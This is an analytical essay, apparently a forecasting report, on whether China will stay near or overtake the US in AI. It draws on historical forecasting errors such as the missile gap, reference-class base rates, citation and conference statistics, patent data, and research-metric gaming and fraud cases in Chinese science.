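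The "missile gap" was a more dangerous mistake of the same kind. After Sputnik, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 500 operational ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. In February 1960 it lowered the estimate for mid-1961 to between 140 and 200. In September 1961 it estimated 10 to 25, which was still somewhat high, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970).

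Analysts knew a lot about Soviet missile tests but almost nothing about production. They assumed that a country able to build the missile would build it steadily and in quantity. The Soviets had apparently decided in 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a better model, though Khrushchev boasted of mass production. Self-interest made the estimates worse. The US Air Force, which stood to gain from a larger threat, expected about 200 missiles by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy expected about 50. Satellite photographs settled the argument, and Bird and Bird conclude that the United States was ahead by 1961.

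In February 1961 Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimates, admitted in a draft briefing that the evidence on missile numbers was so poor that the analysts would rather have given no figures. They gave them because the missile was too important to ignore. A range wide enough to include a very small force would have been more honest.

### Forecasts that reasoned from the political system

Sceptics of Chinese innovation in the early 2010s knew that China had many engineers but doubted its system. *Chinese Can Innovate–But China Can't* (2013) noted that China produced more than a million engineering graduates a year, seven times the American number, then raised doubts about that system. The Diplomat's *Why China Can't Innovate* (2014) argued that Xi praised innovation in the abstract but that China's system did little to encourage it in practice. According to Brookings' *The Ties that Bind*, a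 Harvard Business Review article that year predicted that Chinese innovation would wane because Beijing controlled the universities too tightly.

Chinese innovation did not wane. By October 2026 a Beijing start-up had the fourth-ranked AI model in the world, and most of DeepSeek's engineers had trained in the universities that the Harvard Business Review had worried about. The sceptics may well have been right that the system makes innovation harder, as Acemoglu also argues. But they concluded that innovation was unlikely without asking how much harder it would be, or how far a country with so many engineers could make up for the difficulty. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* (2026) argues that when DeepSeek surprised American observers in January 2025, too many of them still believed, against the available evidence, that China could not make AI breakthroughs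 of its own.

In 2020, a group of AI scholars made a more careful forecast, arguing that China was even less likely to overtake the United States in AI than Japan had been to dominate computers in the 1980s. American labs still lead, so the forecast has held up so far. The scholars were also right that surveillance data would not help much with other tasks. Their main argument has held up less well. They expected methods that depended on huge amounts of data to run into diminishing returns, perhaps even another "AI winter", and thought the lead would go to whoever got past them. But much of the progress since then, including ChatGPT, came from larger models trained on more data with more chips.

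Some forecasts were good. American intelligence had warned of a Soviet satellite before Sputnik, and Eisenhower said he had been worrying about such a launch for three years or more, according to Ryan and Keeley's *Sputnik and US Intelligence*. The CIA also judged correctly in 1985 that the Soviets had little prospect of catching up in computers. Its analysts estimated the American lead in years for each kind of equipment, from microprocessors to supercomputers, and explained what was holding the Soviets back.

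Forecasters who got it wrong mostly underestimated how quickly a rival would reach a goal that someone else had already reached, or overestimated its chances of pulling ahead. They made the first mistake with the Soviet bomb and Chinese AI, and the second with Soviet output and the Fifth Generation project. This sample is small, and it is biased because people remember famous mistakes better than dull successes.

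### Choosing a reference class

Forecasters often start by asking how frequently something happened in a set of similar cases, called a reference class. The estimate for China depends heavily on which reference class they choose. The table below uses the cases above and turns each count into a probability by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so three successes in three attempts give a probability of four in five. This method, which goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, keeps a handful of cases from producing 0% or 100%.

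| Cases treated as similar to Chinese AI | Successes | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet bomb, ICBM and satellite | 3 of 3 | 80% |
| South Korea and Taiwan, catching up | 2 of 2 | 75% |
| All five Soviet cases, including genetics and computers | 3 of 5 | 57% |
| Soviet genetics and computers | 0 of 2 | 25% |
| South Korea and Taiwan, leading while still authoritarian | 0 of 2 | 25% |
| All autocracies in 2025, staying near the AI frontier | 1 of 92 | 2% |

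The same history supports any starting figure from 2% to 80%, so someone could make China look strong or weak by choosing which row to use, without getting any facts wrong. The figures are also less reliable than they look, because the ICBM and the satellite relied on the same rocket, and both Korean and Taiwanese companies had American help and customers.

Still, some rows fit China better than others. The last row fits poorly because it describes a typical autocracy, such as Belarus or Laos, while China is already close to the frontier. The Soviet weapons row fits a country that is following, as Soviet physicists followed the American bomb, and the rows at 25% fit a country trying to lead. A forecaster could therefore reasonably start near 75% for China staying close and near 25% for China taking the lead.

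Forecasters should quickly replace these starting points with direct evidence. The best evidence on whether China will stay within twelve months of the United States until 2030 is the recent lag. At its widest between 2023 and 2025, it reached 14 months, so China would already have exceeded the twelve-month limit once.

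## How good is Chinese research once volume is set aside?

Chinese companies can stay a few months behind American ones by learning from them, but to take the lead they would need original ideas. Published research gives some evidence on whether China produces them. China publishes more research than any other country, so the dispute is about quality, and every measure of quality is incomplete.

### From all papers to the best papers

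China became the largest producer of scientific papers in 2016, according to American government statistics cited in *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact* (Deng, Ma and Liu, 2026). A paper count shows roughly how many people do research in a country and how much pressure they feel to publish, but it gives a forgotten paper the same weight as a major discovery.

A stricter test counts only the most-cited papers. In *A discussion of measuring the top-1% most-highly cited publications*, Wagner, Zhang and Leydesdorff (2022) ranked all 2,041,287 papers from 2019 in the Web of Science, a large database of academic journals, by the citations they had received by March 2021. Papers in the top 1% had at least 38 each. Of China's papers, 1.67% were in this group, compared with 1.62% of United States papers and 1% of papers worldwide. The difference between the two countries is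 not statistically significant, but the United States had led by a significant margin in earlier years.

The US National Science Board, which reports on the state of American science, had put the United States well ahead. Its analysts divided each paper's citations by the average for its field, because a good paper in mathematics usually collects far fewer citations than a good paper in medicine. Wagner and colleagues objected that a few famous papers pull these averages up, and that the journal a paper appears in is a poor guide to its field. David Campbell of Science-Metrix, whose method the Board used, replied that without this adjustment, heavily cited fields count for too much. Campbell's point matters more for forecasting, because a country can raise its unadjusted score by moving scientists into heavily cited fields, even if none of them do better work than their foreign competitors.

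Wagner and colleagues also give each country full credit for a joint paper, and joint papers do unusually well. Papers with authors from two of China, the United States and the European Union reached the top 1% almost twice as often, and papers with authors from all three did so about twice as often again. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) therefore looks separately at papers that Chinese scientists wrote without foreign co-authors, which made up about 82% of China's output in 2025. On a scale where 1 is the world average for the same field and year, the citation impact of these papers rose from 0.85 in 2018 to about 1.01 roughly seven years later. That suggests they have caught up with the world average, unless Chinese scientists are just citing one another more. Papers with foreign co-authors scored between 1.72 and 1.86 from 2018 to 2022.

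The Nature Index counts papers published in a list of respected journals and ignores citations, so its quality filter is the journals' editors and reviewers. Research Information's *China extends lead in Nature Index global research rankings* reports that China's output on the 2026 index grew by 22.4% between 2024 and 2025, while no other country in the top ten reached 10%. Nine of the ten leading institutions are Chinese, and the exception is Harvard, in third place. The United States leads in health sciences and social sciences.

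This is still a measure of volume, although of better papers. The top institution, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is a national network of institutes larger than any single university. The 2026 edition added 17 applied-science journals, 15 social-science journals and a conference. The organisers recalculated the 2024 figures with the new list, so the growth rate uses the same list for both years. But the additions may partly explain why the number of Chinese institutions rose from eight in the previous ranking to nine.

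### Who cites Chinese papers?

Citations are a good measure of quality only if scientists cite work because it is useful. According to Deng and colleagues, Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy found in 2022 that 62% of citations to China's top papers came from within China, compared with 24% for the United States.

Size alone explains some of this. If Chinese scientists write a quarter of the world's papers, about a quarter of the citations to any paper should come from China, even if nobody favours compatriots. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025), in *Paper tiger?*, tried to separate this effect from home bias, the extent to which researchers cite their compatriots more than size would predict. They selected 461 English-language journals that were in the top tenth of their field on two measures of influence, covering 20 fields in the physical sciences, engineering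 and biomedicine. These journals published 3.75 million articles from 2000 to 2021, which received about 202 million citations from papers in the Web of Science. When an article had authors in several countries, the researchers divided the credit among those countries.

Their benchmark assumes that every country spreads its citations in the same way. The number of citations that country *i* should receive from country *j* is then:

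expected citations = (all citations *i* receives) × (*j*'s share of the world's papers)

When *i* and *j* are the same country, this gives the expected number of home citations. Home bias is the difference between the actual and expected shares:

home bias = (home citations ÷ all citations received) − (the country's share of the world's papers)

China received 57.2% of its citations from home. Its home bias, which is that figure minus its share of the papers, was 42.3%, implying that it wrote 14.9% of them. The United States had a home share of 37.1% and a bias of 15.9%, implying that it wrote 21.2% of the papers. Iran and India had the largest biases after China, at 23.2% each. China had the largest bias in 18 of the 20 fields, and its bias grew steadily from 28.5% for articles published in 2000.

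Qiu and colleagues then corrected the rankings by replacing each country's actual home citations with the number that the benchmark predicts. Suppose a country has *T* citations in total, a home share of *h* and a share *p* of the world's papers. Its foreign citations, *T*(1 − *h*), stay as they are. Its home citations fall from *Th* to *Tp*. The adjusted total is therefore *T*(1 − *h*) + *Tp*, which is the same as *T* × (1 − (*h* − *p*)). Since *h* − *p* is the home bias, this simplifies to:

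adjusted citations = total citations × (1 − home bias)

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Total citations, 2000–2021 | 16.9 million | 81 million |
| Share from home | 57.2% | 37.1% |
| Share expected from home | 14.9% | 21.2% |
| Home bias | 42.3% | 15.9% |
| Adjusted citations | 9.75 million | 68 million |

Britain began with 13.8 million citations and Germany with 12.2 million. Both lose a much smaller share than China does, so China falls from second place to fourth. The American total goes from about five times China's to seven times. China's average falls from 39.7 citations per paper to 23.0, and its world rank on that measure falls from 14th to 20th.

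China's home bias in citations probably has something to do with how Chinese science works, since neither distance nor language explains it and China's home bias in trade is among the lowest of the countries compared. Qiu and colleagues mention the suggestion that Chinese scholars cite senior compatriots who may later judge their grants and promotions, but they did not test any mechanism.

The correction is probably too harsh. It counts every home citation above the benchmark as undeserved, but a battery researcher has good reason to cite Chinese work if much of the best work is Chinese. By 2021, China was publishing 45% of the materials science articles in leading journals. Qiu and colleagues offer some evidence for the correction: in countries with a strong home bias, home citations are less likely than foreign ones to come from papers on a related topic. Some of those citations may be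 courtesies, but the evidence does not show that all the surplus ones are.

The benchmark also averages over 22 years in which China's share of articles in the leading journals rose from 1.1% to 25.8%. Most of the Chinese articles and the papers citing them are recent, so China's share of the scientists who could have cited them was probably higher than 14.9%. When Qiu and colleagues compared countries field by field and period by period, China's home bias averaged about 30 percentage points. That average gives the early years, when the bias was smaller, as much weight as the later ones, so a fair figure is probably between 30 and 42. With a bias of 30 points, China would keep about 11.8 million citations, roughly level with Britain and Germany. Its fall to fourth place is therefore less certain than the existence of a home bias.

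The data also end in 2021, and China's purely domestic papers reached the world average in citation impact only around 2024 or 2025.

Deng and colleagues used data up to 2025 and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. To estimate how often Chinese papers would cite one another by chance, they built a network of about 45 million papers and randomly shuffled the citation links ten times, keeping each paper's publication year, number of references and number of citations. Chinese papers cite one another more often than chance would predict, but the ratio of actual to chance citations has been falling for about 15 years and is fairly low compared with the ratios for the United States, Britain, Germany and India. The raw share of Chinese papers' citations that come from within China, however, is above 50% and still rising.

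The two studies can disagree about the trend partly because Qiu and colleagues subtract the expected share from the actual one, while Deng and colleagues divide the actual share by the expected one. Suppose that China's share of the world's papers rises from 10% to 30%, and the share of its citations that come from home rises from 35% to 60%. Its home bias then grows from 25 points to 30 if measured by subtraction, but shrinks from 3.5 to 2 if measured by division. A ratio tends to fall as a country grows because the home share can't exceed 100%, so a country with 30% of the papers can't have a ratio above 3.3. The falling ratio is therefore weak evidence that Chinese scientists have become more open to foreign work. Subtraction is better for correcting citation totals, because it gives the number of surplus citations. But Deng and colleagues handle time better, since their shuffling compares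 each paper only with others from the right years.

Deng and colleagues work at Chinese state institutions and had state funding, which is a reason for some caution. But Qiu also works at a Chinese university in Shanghai, and the National Natural Science Foundation of China helped fund the less flattering study.

Foreign citations are also biased. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026) finds that researchers elsewhere still cite Chinese work less, and American work more, than they would without national preferences, although the gap for Chinese work has narrowed. Removing China's excess domestic citations without correcting for this foreign bias will underrate Chinese research and overrate American research.

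### Following trends and starting them

Citation counts do not distinguish a paper that opened a new subject from a good paper on an already popular one. In *China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones*, Lockhart, Sourati and colleagues (2026) tried to tell the two kinds apart in tens of millions of papers published since 1990.

On a map of science that places related keywords close together, an emerging area is a cluster of keywords that are moving closer while the number of papers on them grows quickly. Chinese scientists appear in nearly three times as many of these areas as American scientists do, with four times as many people in each. China took the lead in emerging areas about a decade ago, before it led in the number of papers.

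Lockhart and colleagues call a paper prescient if it combined ideas in a way that was very surprising when it came out but had become normal two years later. They measured this from a paper's keywords and, separately, from the journals it cited, which show the disciplines it drew on. China has the most papers with prescient keywords because it publishes so much, but per paper it is somewhat behind the West. It is much further behind the United States, Britain and the European Union in drawing on disciplines that are rarely combined. Chinese papers that score well on the journal measure tend to fall just inside the top 10%, while American and European ones are more common in the top 1%.

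Lockhart and colleagues rebuilt the maps for each country without that country's own papers, to see how its work looks from outside. China's lead in emerging areas hardly changed, so Chinese scientists are not simply following one another into subjects that nobody else cares about. The American and European advantage in combining disciplines also remained. Every country looked less prescient on keywords.

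The measure may still favour the West. An odd idea from Stanford is more likely to catch on than the same idea from a provincial Chinese university, so prescience partly reflects prestige. Lockhart and colleagues raise this possibility but note that it can't explain why India also does well. The two-year window also misses ideas that take a decade or more to succeed, such as the neural networks behind modern AI, which took several decades.

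Other measures of originality give conflicting results. A paper counts as disruptive if later papers cite it without citing the work it built on. Lockhart and colleagues find that the share of Chinese papers that are highly disruptive has been falling, while Deng and colleagues, who use a modified version of the index, find that China is catching up with the West. A forecaster should not rely much on any one of these indices. Still, what Chinese AI companies have done since 2023 fits the picture of a country that spots promising subjects early and puts many people to work on them.

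### Papers at AI conferences

AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences. NeurIPS and ICLR, two of the most prestigious, reject most submissions. NeurIPS 2025 accepted 5,290 of 21,575 main-track submissions, according to Xiamen University's *NeurIPS 2025 showcases cutting-edge AI research* (2025), and ICLR (2026) reported accepting 5,355 of 19,525.

*The New Map of Frontier AI Research at NeurIPS 2025* (Praas, Balland and colleagues, 2025) found that China became the largest contributor to NeurIPS in 2025. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* lists 12,046 authorships from China and 9,058 from the United States, with South Korea far behind at 1,120. Among the eight institutions with the most authorships, Google was the only one outside mainland China and Hong Kong. Counting authorships favours large teams, however, because a paper with ten authors counts ten times.

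China's lead over the United States at ICLR 2026 depended on how analysts divided credit for papers among institutions. The computer scientist Dmytro Lopushanskyy first gave every institution one point for each paper it appeared on, so a paper by four Chinese universities earned four points and a paper by Stanford alone earned one. By that method, mainland China had about 44% of the total among the top 50 institutions and the United States about 32%, according to South China Morning Post's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026). When Lopushanskyy split a single point among the institutions on each paper, China had 28.1% and the United States 28.3%.

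The second method is fairer because it gives every paper the same weight. Some of the difference may also come from the list of 50, which leaves out countries' smaller universities and companies. The same conference can show a large Chinese lead or a tie, depending on the method.

The choice of papers for talks within the conference is more revealing. Reviewers select about 4% of accepted papers for a talk, known as an oral, and most of the rest appear as posters. AI World's *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026) found that Chinese institutions had about 40% of the author affiliations on posters but 30% on orals, while American institutions had about 30% on posters and 40% on orals. Based on those round figures, an American affiliation was about 1.7 times as likely as a Chinese one to be on an oral paper.

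Conference awards are too few to add much evidence about research quality. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) reports that the lead researchers on the three best papers at NeurIPS 2025 came from Alibaba's Qwen team, Princeton and the University of Washington. At ICLR 2026, two of the three award-winning papers came from American institutions and one from a European group.

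Older citation studies of AI suggest a similar pattern. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that Chinese researchers wrote half as many of the most-cited 5% of AI papers as Americans did in 2010 and an equal number in 2019. About 35% of the citations to China's leading AI papers came from abroad. Chinese work stood out in computer vision and in applications to surveillance and industry, while American work stood out in new algorithms such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

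The American lead is much larger among the top 1% of papers. AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, in *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, studied 5.4 million AI papers from 2000 to 2021. They credited each paper to its last author's country, because the last author usually runs the laboratory. The United States wrote 25% of all the papers and 43.9% of the top 1%, while China wrote 18% of all the papers and 10.9% of the top 1%. China's share of the top papers rose over the period, so by 2021 it was higher than this average.

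AlShebli and colleagues also found that China had caught up in how unusually its AI papers combined journals, but not in how unusually they combined keywords. This is roughly the reverse of what Lockhart and colleagues found for science as a whole. However, the two studies covered different periods, and AlShebli and colleagues did not check whether the unusual ideas later caught on. For AI, though, Lockhart and colleagues found that the United States still has an advantage in prescient work.

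The leading American labs keep their best methods secret, so a Chinese lead at NeurIPS could partly reflect that more Chinese researchers work at places that let them publish. Conference shares are therefore a better guide to how many capable researchers a country has than to which country has the best methods.

### AI patents

Patents cover more of what companies do, and China's lead in AI patents looks enormous. Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, trained a language model to recognise AI patents from their text, because only about 40% of the patents flagged by the US patent office's own classifier were about AI. For the new classifier, the figure was 97%, and it found 91% of the AI patents in the test data.

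Fang and colleagues found that the Chinese patent office granted 183,302 AI patents in 2023 and the American office 48,197. These figures count patents by the office that granted them, so the American total includes patents held by foreign companies such as Samsung and Canon. AI made up about a fifth of all patents in both countries. China granted nearly four times as many AI patents because it granted nearly four times as many patents overall.

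Companies may file many patents just to collect subsidies. To test this, Fang and colleagues estimated each patent's value from how the company's share price moved around the day the patent was granted. In both China and the United States, AI patents were worth more than other patents. The average Chinese patent was worth less than the average American one, which Fang and colleagues attribute to differences in the size and value of the two markets. The results suggest that Chinese AI patents have some value, although a share price could also rise because a patent brought the company a subsidy.

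The share-price evidence covers only listed companies. SCCEI's *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, a Stanford research centre's summary of the study, extends it to patents held by universities and state-owned enterprises, but Fang and colleagues relied on citations for organisations without listed shares. They report that private Chinese companies cited AI patents from state firms and research institutions at a combined rate of 0.533, against 0.467 for patents from other private companies. Private firms evidently find some use for state-sector inventions. But the two rates add up to one, so they are probably shares of citations, and the state sector might receive more simply because it holds more patents.

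Patent citations also show which country learns more from the other. Fang and colleagues calculated how often Chinese patents cite American ones relative to Chinese ones, adjusting for the number of patents available to cite in each country. Chinese AI patents cite American patents more than Chinese patents in other fields do, while American AI patents cite Chinese patents less than American patents in other fields do. The imbalance is largest in algorithms and data, and hardware is closer to balanced. This is what one would expect if China was following the United States in AI, at least until 2023, when the data end. Patents granted in 2023 were usually applied for a few years earlier, so the study describes Chinese AI before DeepSeek became well known.

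### Chinese science and Chinese AI research

In science as a whole, China is now a peer of the United States in some fields and well behind in others. By 2021 it was the largest publisher in the leading journals in seven of the 20 fields that Qiu and colleagues studied, and the United States led in the other 13. China is strongest in materials, engineering and agriculture. The American lead is clearest in medicine and biology, where Wagner and colleagues also found the United States ahead. The average American paper is probably still better, by less than Qiu and colleagues' correction implies but by more than the near tie that Wagner and colleagues found.

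AI is one of China's stronger subjects, and the evidence on it is more recent and depends less on citations. By ICLR's count with shared credit, China and the United States produced the same amount of accepted work in 2026. The United States had more of the papers that reviewers rated highest, and most of the influential new algorithms up to 2019 were American. The gap in top-rated papers is fairly small and could close within a few years. The gap in influential algorithms matters more for the frontier, and published papers are a poor guide to it.

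For a forecaster who started from the historical record, with about 75% on China staying close and 25% on China taking the lead, this evidence supports the 75% more than it changes the 25%. A country with as many accepted AI papers as the United States is unlikely to fall far behind for lack of capable researchers. To raise the 25% much, a forecaster would want to see Chinese institutions win as large a share of orals as of posters, and American labs adopt Chinese methods as often as Chinese labs adopt American ones.

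## How do incentives in Chinese science lead to metric gaming?

Universities and ministries in China have long rewarded scientists for things that are easy to count, above all papers in foreign journals. Under Goodhart's law, such counts should become less informative as the rewards grow, and some rewards grew to several times a professor's salary. Forecasters who use Chinese paper counts or research budgets therefore need some idea of how inflated those figures are.

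### Cash for papers

Around 1990, the physics department at Nanjing University began paying its scientists $25 for each paper in a journal covered by the Web of Science. The university later led the country in such papers for seven years in a row, and other universities copied the scheme. *Publish or impoverish* (Quan, Chen and Shu, 2017) examines 168 reward policies from 100 Chinese universities, dating from 1999 to 2016. A single paper could earn from $30 to $165,000. The average payment for a paper in Nature or Science rose from $26,212 in 2008 to $43,783 in 2016, about five times the average professor's annual salary of roughly $8,600.

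A professor at Heilongjiang University published 279 papers in a single crystallography journal and collected more than half of the cash rewards his university paid out between 2004 and 2009. The papers reported new crystal structures found in his laboratory. This was not fraud, but the reward scheme gave him no reason to attempt slower or riskier work.

Less prestigious Chinese universities paid the most for published papers. In 2016, ordinary universities offered an average of $63,187 for a paper in Nature or Science, while the 39 most elite offered $38,846. For a paper in PLOS One, a much less selective journal, ordinary universities offered $1,661 and the elite ones $401. A university's paper count affects its ranking and its applications for government money, so lower-ranked universities had more to gain from each extra paper.

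Quan and colleagues did not test whether the bonuses raised output. China's papers in the Web of Science increased about 17-fold between 1995 and 2013, but its research spending increased more than 30-fold, so the growth might have happened without bonuses. Corrections to papers by Chinese authors also rose, from two in 1996 to 1,234 in 2016, partly because Chinese authors published more papers.

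### Promotion, titles and targets

Doctorates and promotions were probably larger rewards than cash. Law reports in *Student Geng's battle against academic fraud* that most Chinese universities strictly require articles in leading journals for both. Many hospitals have judged their doctors in a similar way, although a doctor on a busy ward may have no laboratory and no time to use one.

The pressure starts in Beijing, where the education ministry launched Project 211 in 1995. The project selected about a hundred universities, which received about 70% of national research funding. A university president who wants to stay in such a group sets targets for the faculties. Deans then ask for a little more than they need in case someone falls short, and professors do the same with their students. Chinese speakers call this *cengceng jiama*, or adding weight at every level. A reasonable ministry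 goal can become impossible by the time it reaches a laboratory, though the evidence for this comes mostly from scientists' own accounts, and it is hard to say how much of the pressure officials intended.

National talent titles give scientists even more to gain. The best known are Distinguished Young Scholar, which comes with a grant from the NSFC, and Yangtze River Scholar. Some of the science ministry's largest grants have required recommendations from people with titles like these, so a title gives its holder influence over other scientists' funding as well as a better salary. The highest title is membership of the Chinese Academy of Sciences or the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Hunan province has required members' employers to provide them with a car and driver, a starting research budget of at least a million yuan (about $150,000) and more than twice a normal professor's salary.

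*Social Ties and Favoritism in Chinese Science* (Fisman, Shi and colleagues, 2017) studies elections to the Chinese Academies of Sciences and Engineering, in which existing members choose new ones. From 2001 to 2013, candidates born in the same city as someone on their department's standing committee, which organises the vote, were 39% more likely to win. The tie made no difference in the first round, when members vote by post and candidates with better publication records do better. It mattered only in the second round, when members meet in person, and a good publication record did not help in that round. Ties to members outside the committee brought no advantage, so the result probably doesn't mean that some cities just produce better scientists.

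Among scientists elected to the academies, those with a hometown tie were about half as likely as the others to have written a paper with over 100 citations. Election more than doubled a scientist's chance of becoming a dean or university president and was associated with about $9.5 million a year in extra government funding for the scientist's institution.

The hometown advantage almost disappeared in 2007, when the academies raised the share of votes a candidate needed from half to two-thirds and started publishing nominees' names online. Fisman and colleagues can only speculate that the voting rule caused the drop, but if it did, China fixed a biased procedure without any political liberalisation. Some favouritism may remain. Bao and Huang (2024), in *Gender-specific favoritism in science*, studied a decade of academy elections and found favouritism through shared hometowns, colleges and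 employers, which helped men more than women. Fisman and colleagues had found no reliable effect from colleges or employers.

### Paper mills

A paper mill is a business that sells fabricated or low-quality research papers, or places on their author lists. Doctors who must publish but can't do research are obvious customers. In a survey of medical residents in southwest China in 2022 and 2023, 46.7% admitted to buying or selling papers, having someone else write their papers, or writing papers for others (cited in Richardson, Hong et al., 2025, *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*).

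Richardson and colleagues assembled 32,786 suspected paper-mill articles from expert-compiled lists. The number of these articles was doubling every 1.5 years, compared with every 3.3 years for retractions and every 15 years for all papers worldwide. They concede that part of the growth may come from people looking harder, but note that experts think most fake papers remain undetected.

Paper mills need help inside journals. At PLOS One, Richardson and colleagues identified 45 editors with suspicious records, 0.25% of the journal's total. These editors handled 1.3% of its articles but 30.2% of those it later retracted. Brokers also adapt when a measure changes. In May 2021, after a major database had stopped listing a group of journals, one company that guaranteed publication replaced them with others on its website.

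Chinese authors make up a very large share of paper mills' known customers. Researchers in China were involved in nearly 88% of retractions of paper-mill articles, according to a finding reported by Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn papers. That is far above China's share of the world's papers, though the figure covers only detected mills.

Fraud varies between subjects, and most of the known cases are in biomedicine. The annual retraction rate peaked at about 4% in research on cancer and microRNAs, which are short molecules that regulate genes, but was about 0.1% in research on the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9. Fraud also affects computing and engineering, where publishers retracted more than a tenth of the papers from each of 45 IEEE conferences between 2009 and 2011. But the companies that build AI models have little use for fake papers, because they don't promote staff for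 publishing. Retraction Watch lists a finding that more than half of AI start-ups worth over $1 billion have never published a paper, though these companies have their own ways of gaming benchmarks.

### Research spending that is not research

Companies can inflate their research budgets much as professors inflate their publication lists. China's InnoCom programme cuts the corporate tax rate to 15% for "high-tech" companies that spend a minimum share of their sales on research. Until 2008 the minimum was 5%, and the normal tax rate for Chinese-owned firms was 33%. Since then the minimum has been 6% for small firms, 4% for medium firms and 3% for large firms, and the normal rate has been 25%.

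Suppose a large company has sales of 300 million yuan and a taxable profit of 30 million, and spends 7.5 million on research. That is 2.5% of sales, so the company misses the 3% threshold by 1.5 million yuan. If it reclassifies 1.5 million of ordinary office costs as research, and meets the other conditions, it cuts its tax bill from 7.5 million yuan to 4.5 million without doing any more research.

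Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, looked for this relabelling in tax returns. An unusually large number of companies reported research spending just above the thresholds for a tax cut. Chinese accounting rules class research as an administrative expense, and the companies' other administrative expenses dropped sharply at the same thresholds. From a model fitted to these patterns, Chen and colleagues estimated that 24.2% of reported research spending was relabelled. They also estimated that doubling real research spending would raise a company's productivity by 9%.

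If about a quarter of reported research spending in China is fictitious, each yuan of real research achieves roughly a third more than the official figures imply. Chen and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why research spending seems to raise productivity less in mainland China than in Taiwan.

Other economists put more weight on research being done by the wrong companies. In *From Imitation to Innovation*, König, Storesletten and colleagues (2022) modelled an economy in which companies improve either by inventing or by copying others, and fitted it to Chinese data from 2007 to 2012. Economic distortions affect which companies choose each route. For example, a state-owned company with cheap loans may run a large research department badly, while a better private company settles for copying because it can't borrow. In *Innovation versus imitation*, their summary for VoxChina, König,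 Song and colleagues (2022) conclude that innovation has contributed a lot to Chinese growth, but that removing distortions would help more than further increases in research spending, which they consider neither necessary nor sufficient to sustain growth.

Both explanations could be partly right. Relabelling means China does less research than it reports but does it fairly well, while misallocation means the research takes place but yields less than it could. Beijing plans to raise research spending by at least 7% a year from 2026 to 2030. If officials again reward companies for reaching a spending target, forecasters should probably expect actual research to grow more slowly than that. Cutting today's national total by a quarter would go too far, though, because that estimate comes from manufacturers' tax returns from more than a decade ago.

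### Reforms since 2018

The government has known about these problems for years. In 2018 several ministries began a campaign against the "four onlys", the habit of judging scientists only by their papers, job titles, degrees and awards. In February 2020 the science and education ministries told universities to stop paying for individual papers and to stop basing promotions directly on counts of indexed papers. Reviewers were supposed to read a few representative works instead, at least a third of them from Chinese journals. The Chinese Academy of Sciences also began publishing a list of journals it considers risky.

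Punishment also became stricter. A 2022 rulebook set common penalties for misconduct. In November 2025 the science ministry started a campaign against scientists with retracted papers, and in February 2026 the National Health Commission began a three-year campaign in medicine, with penalties up to a lifetime ban from state-funded research.

It is hard to tell how well the reforms have worked. By 2021 journals had retracted more than 17,000 papers by Chinese authors, according to Law's account of a Nature news report, but most of those papers probably predate the 2020 rules. In 2026 Law still described journal articles as the hard benchmark for careers. This is unsurprising, since a university with hundreds of applicants needs a quick way to compare them, and counting papers is much faster than reading them.

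Universities began changing their bonuses before the ministries stepped in. Zhejiang University raised its reward for a Nature or Science paper from $6,000 in 2002 to $45,000 in 2015, and over the same period cut its reward for a PLOS One paper from $900 to nothing. Quan and colleagues welcomed this as a shift from quantity to quality. The change reduced the reward for publishing many weak papers, but it also increased the temptation to fake a spectacular one.

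### The Student Geng affair

In January 2025 a team at Tongji University in Shanghai published a paper in Nature reporting that a protein called HDAC6 detects a shortage of the amino acid valine and triggers DNA damage in tumour cells. The finding suggested a new way to treat cancer, and the team called it the result of a decade's work. Reviewers had complained in 2022 about blurry images and missing controls, but a large amount of genetic data persuaded them, according to Caixin Global's *Elite Chinese University Fires Researchers Over Faked Nature Study* (2026).

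Anonymous scientists soon found strange patterns in the numbers and posted them on PubPeer, a website for criticising published papers. One set of 35 measurements differed from another by the same 0.3% throughout, which critics calculated would happen by chance about once in 10²³ attempts. In July 2025 the journal published a correction with replacement images but did not retract the paper.

Geng Hongwei, who had dropped out of a doctorate at Beihang University and made science videos under the name "Student Geng Tells Stories", then released several long videos about the Tongji paper in late March and early April 2026. He called it the fakest in Nature's history. Tongji announced an investigation on 16 April, and Nature added a warning to the paper a week later. On 6 May Tongji fired the lead researcher for fabricating data and removed the senior author as dean of life sciences.

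Geng then turned to research at other universities, mostly by teams led by Distinguished Young Scholars (财新网, *“耿同学”打假的四起学术不端案，被撤销项目追回资金*, 2026). Over 36 days he released eight videos about five holders of national titles at four universities. On average, the universities announced a penalty less than 30 days after opening an inquiry (崔, *学术打假，一场掀桌之战*, 2026). On 30 May Nankai University fired a postdoctoral researcher and removed another dean over a paper in *Nature Cancer*.

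Around the start of July, Xi Jinping told a meeting of the country's leading scientists that China needed "stricter standards" and "more concrete measures" against misconduct. On 30 July the journals retracted the Tongji and Nankai papers. The Nankai authors admitted they had modified some numbers and used template datasets to generate data, but 16 of them opposed the retraction and two agreed to it, according to Caixin Global. A third paper Geng had criticised, from East China Normal University, needed only a correction, and its authors said the main findings still held.

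The NSFC published its own penalties at the end of August. PTI's *China sacks 4 top professors, launches sweeping crackdown against academic misconduct* (2026) dates the notice to 26 August, while 一知's *国家自然基金委通报31个项目* (2026) dates its appearance on the foundation's website to the 28th. The notice covered 31 cases and more than 40 researchers. The foundation took back over 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million) from the four best-known professors and barred them from its grants for three to seven years.

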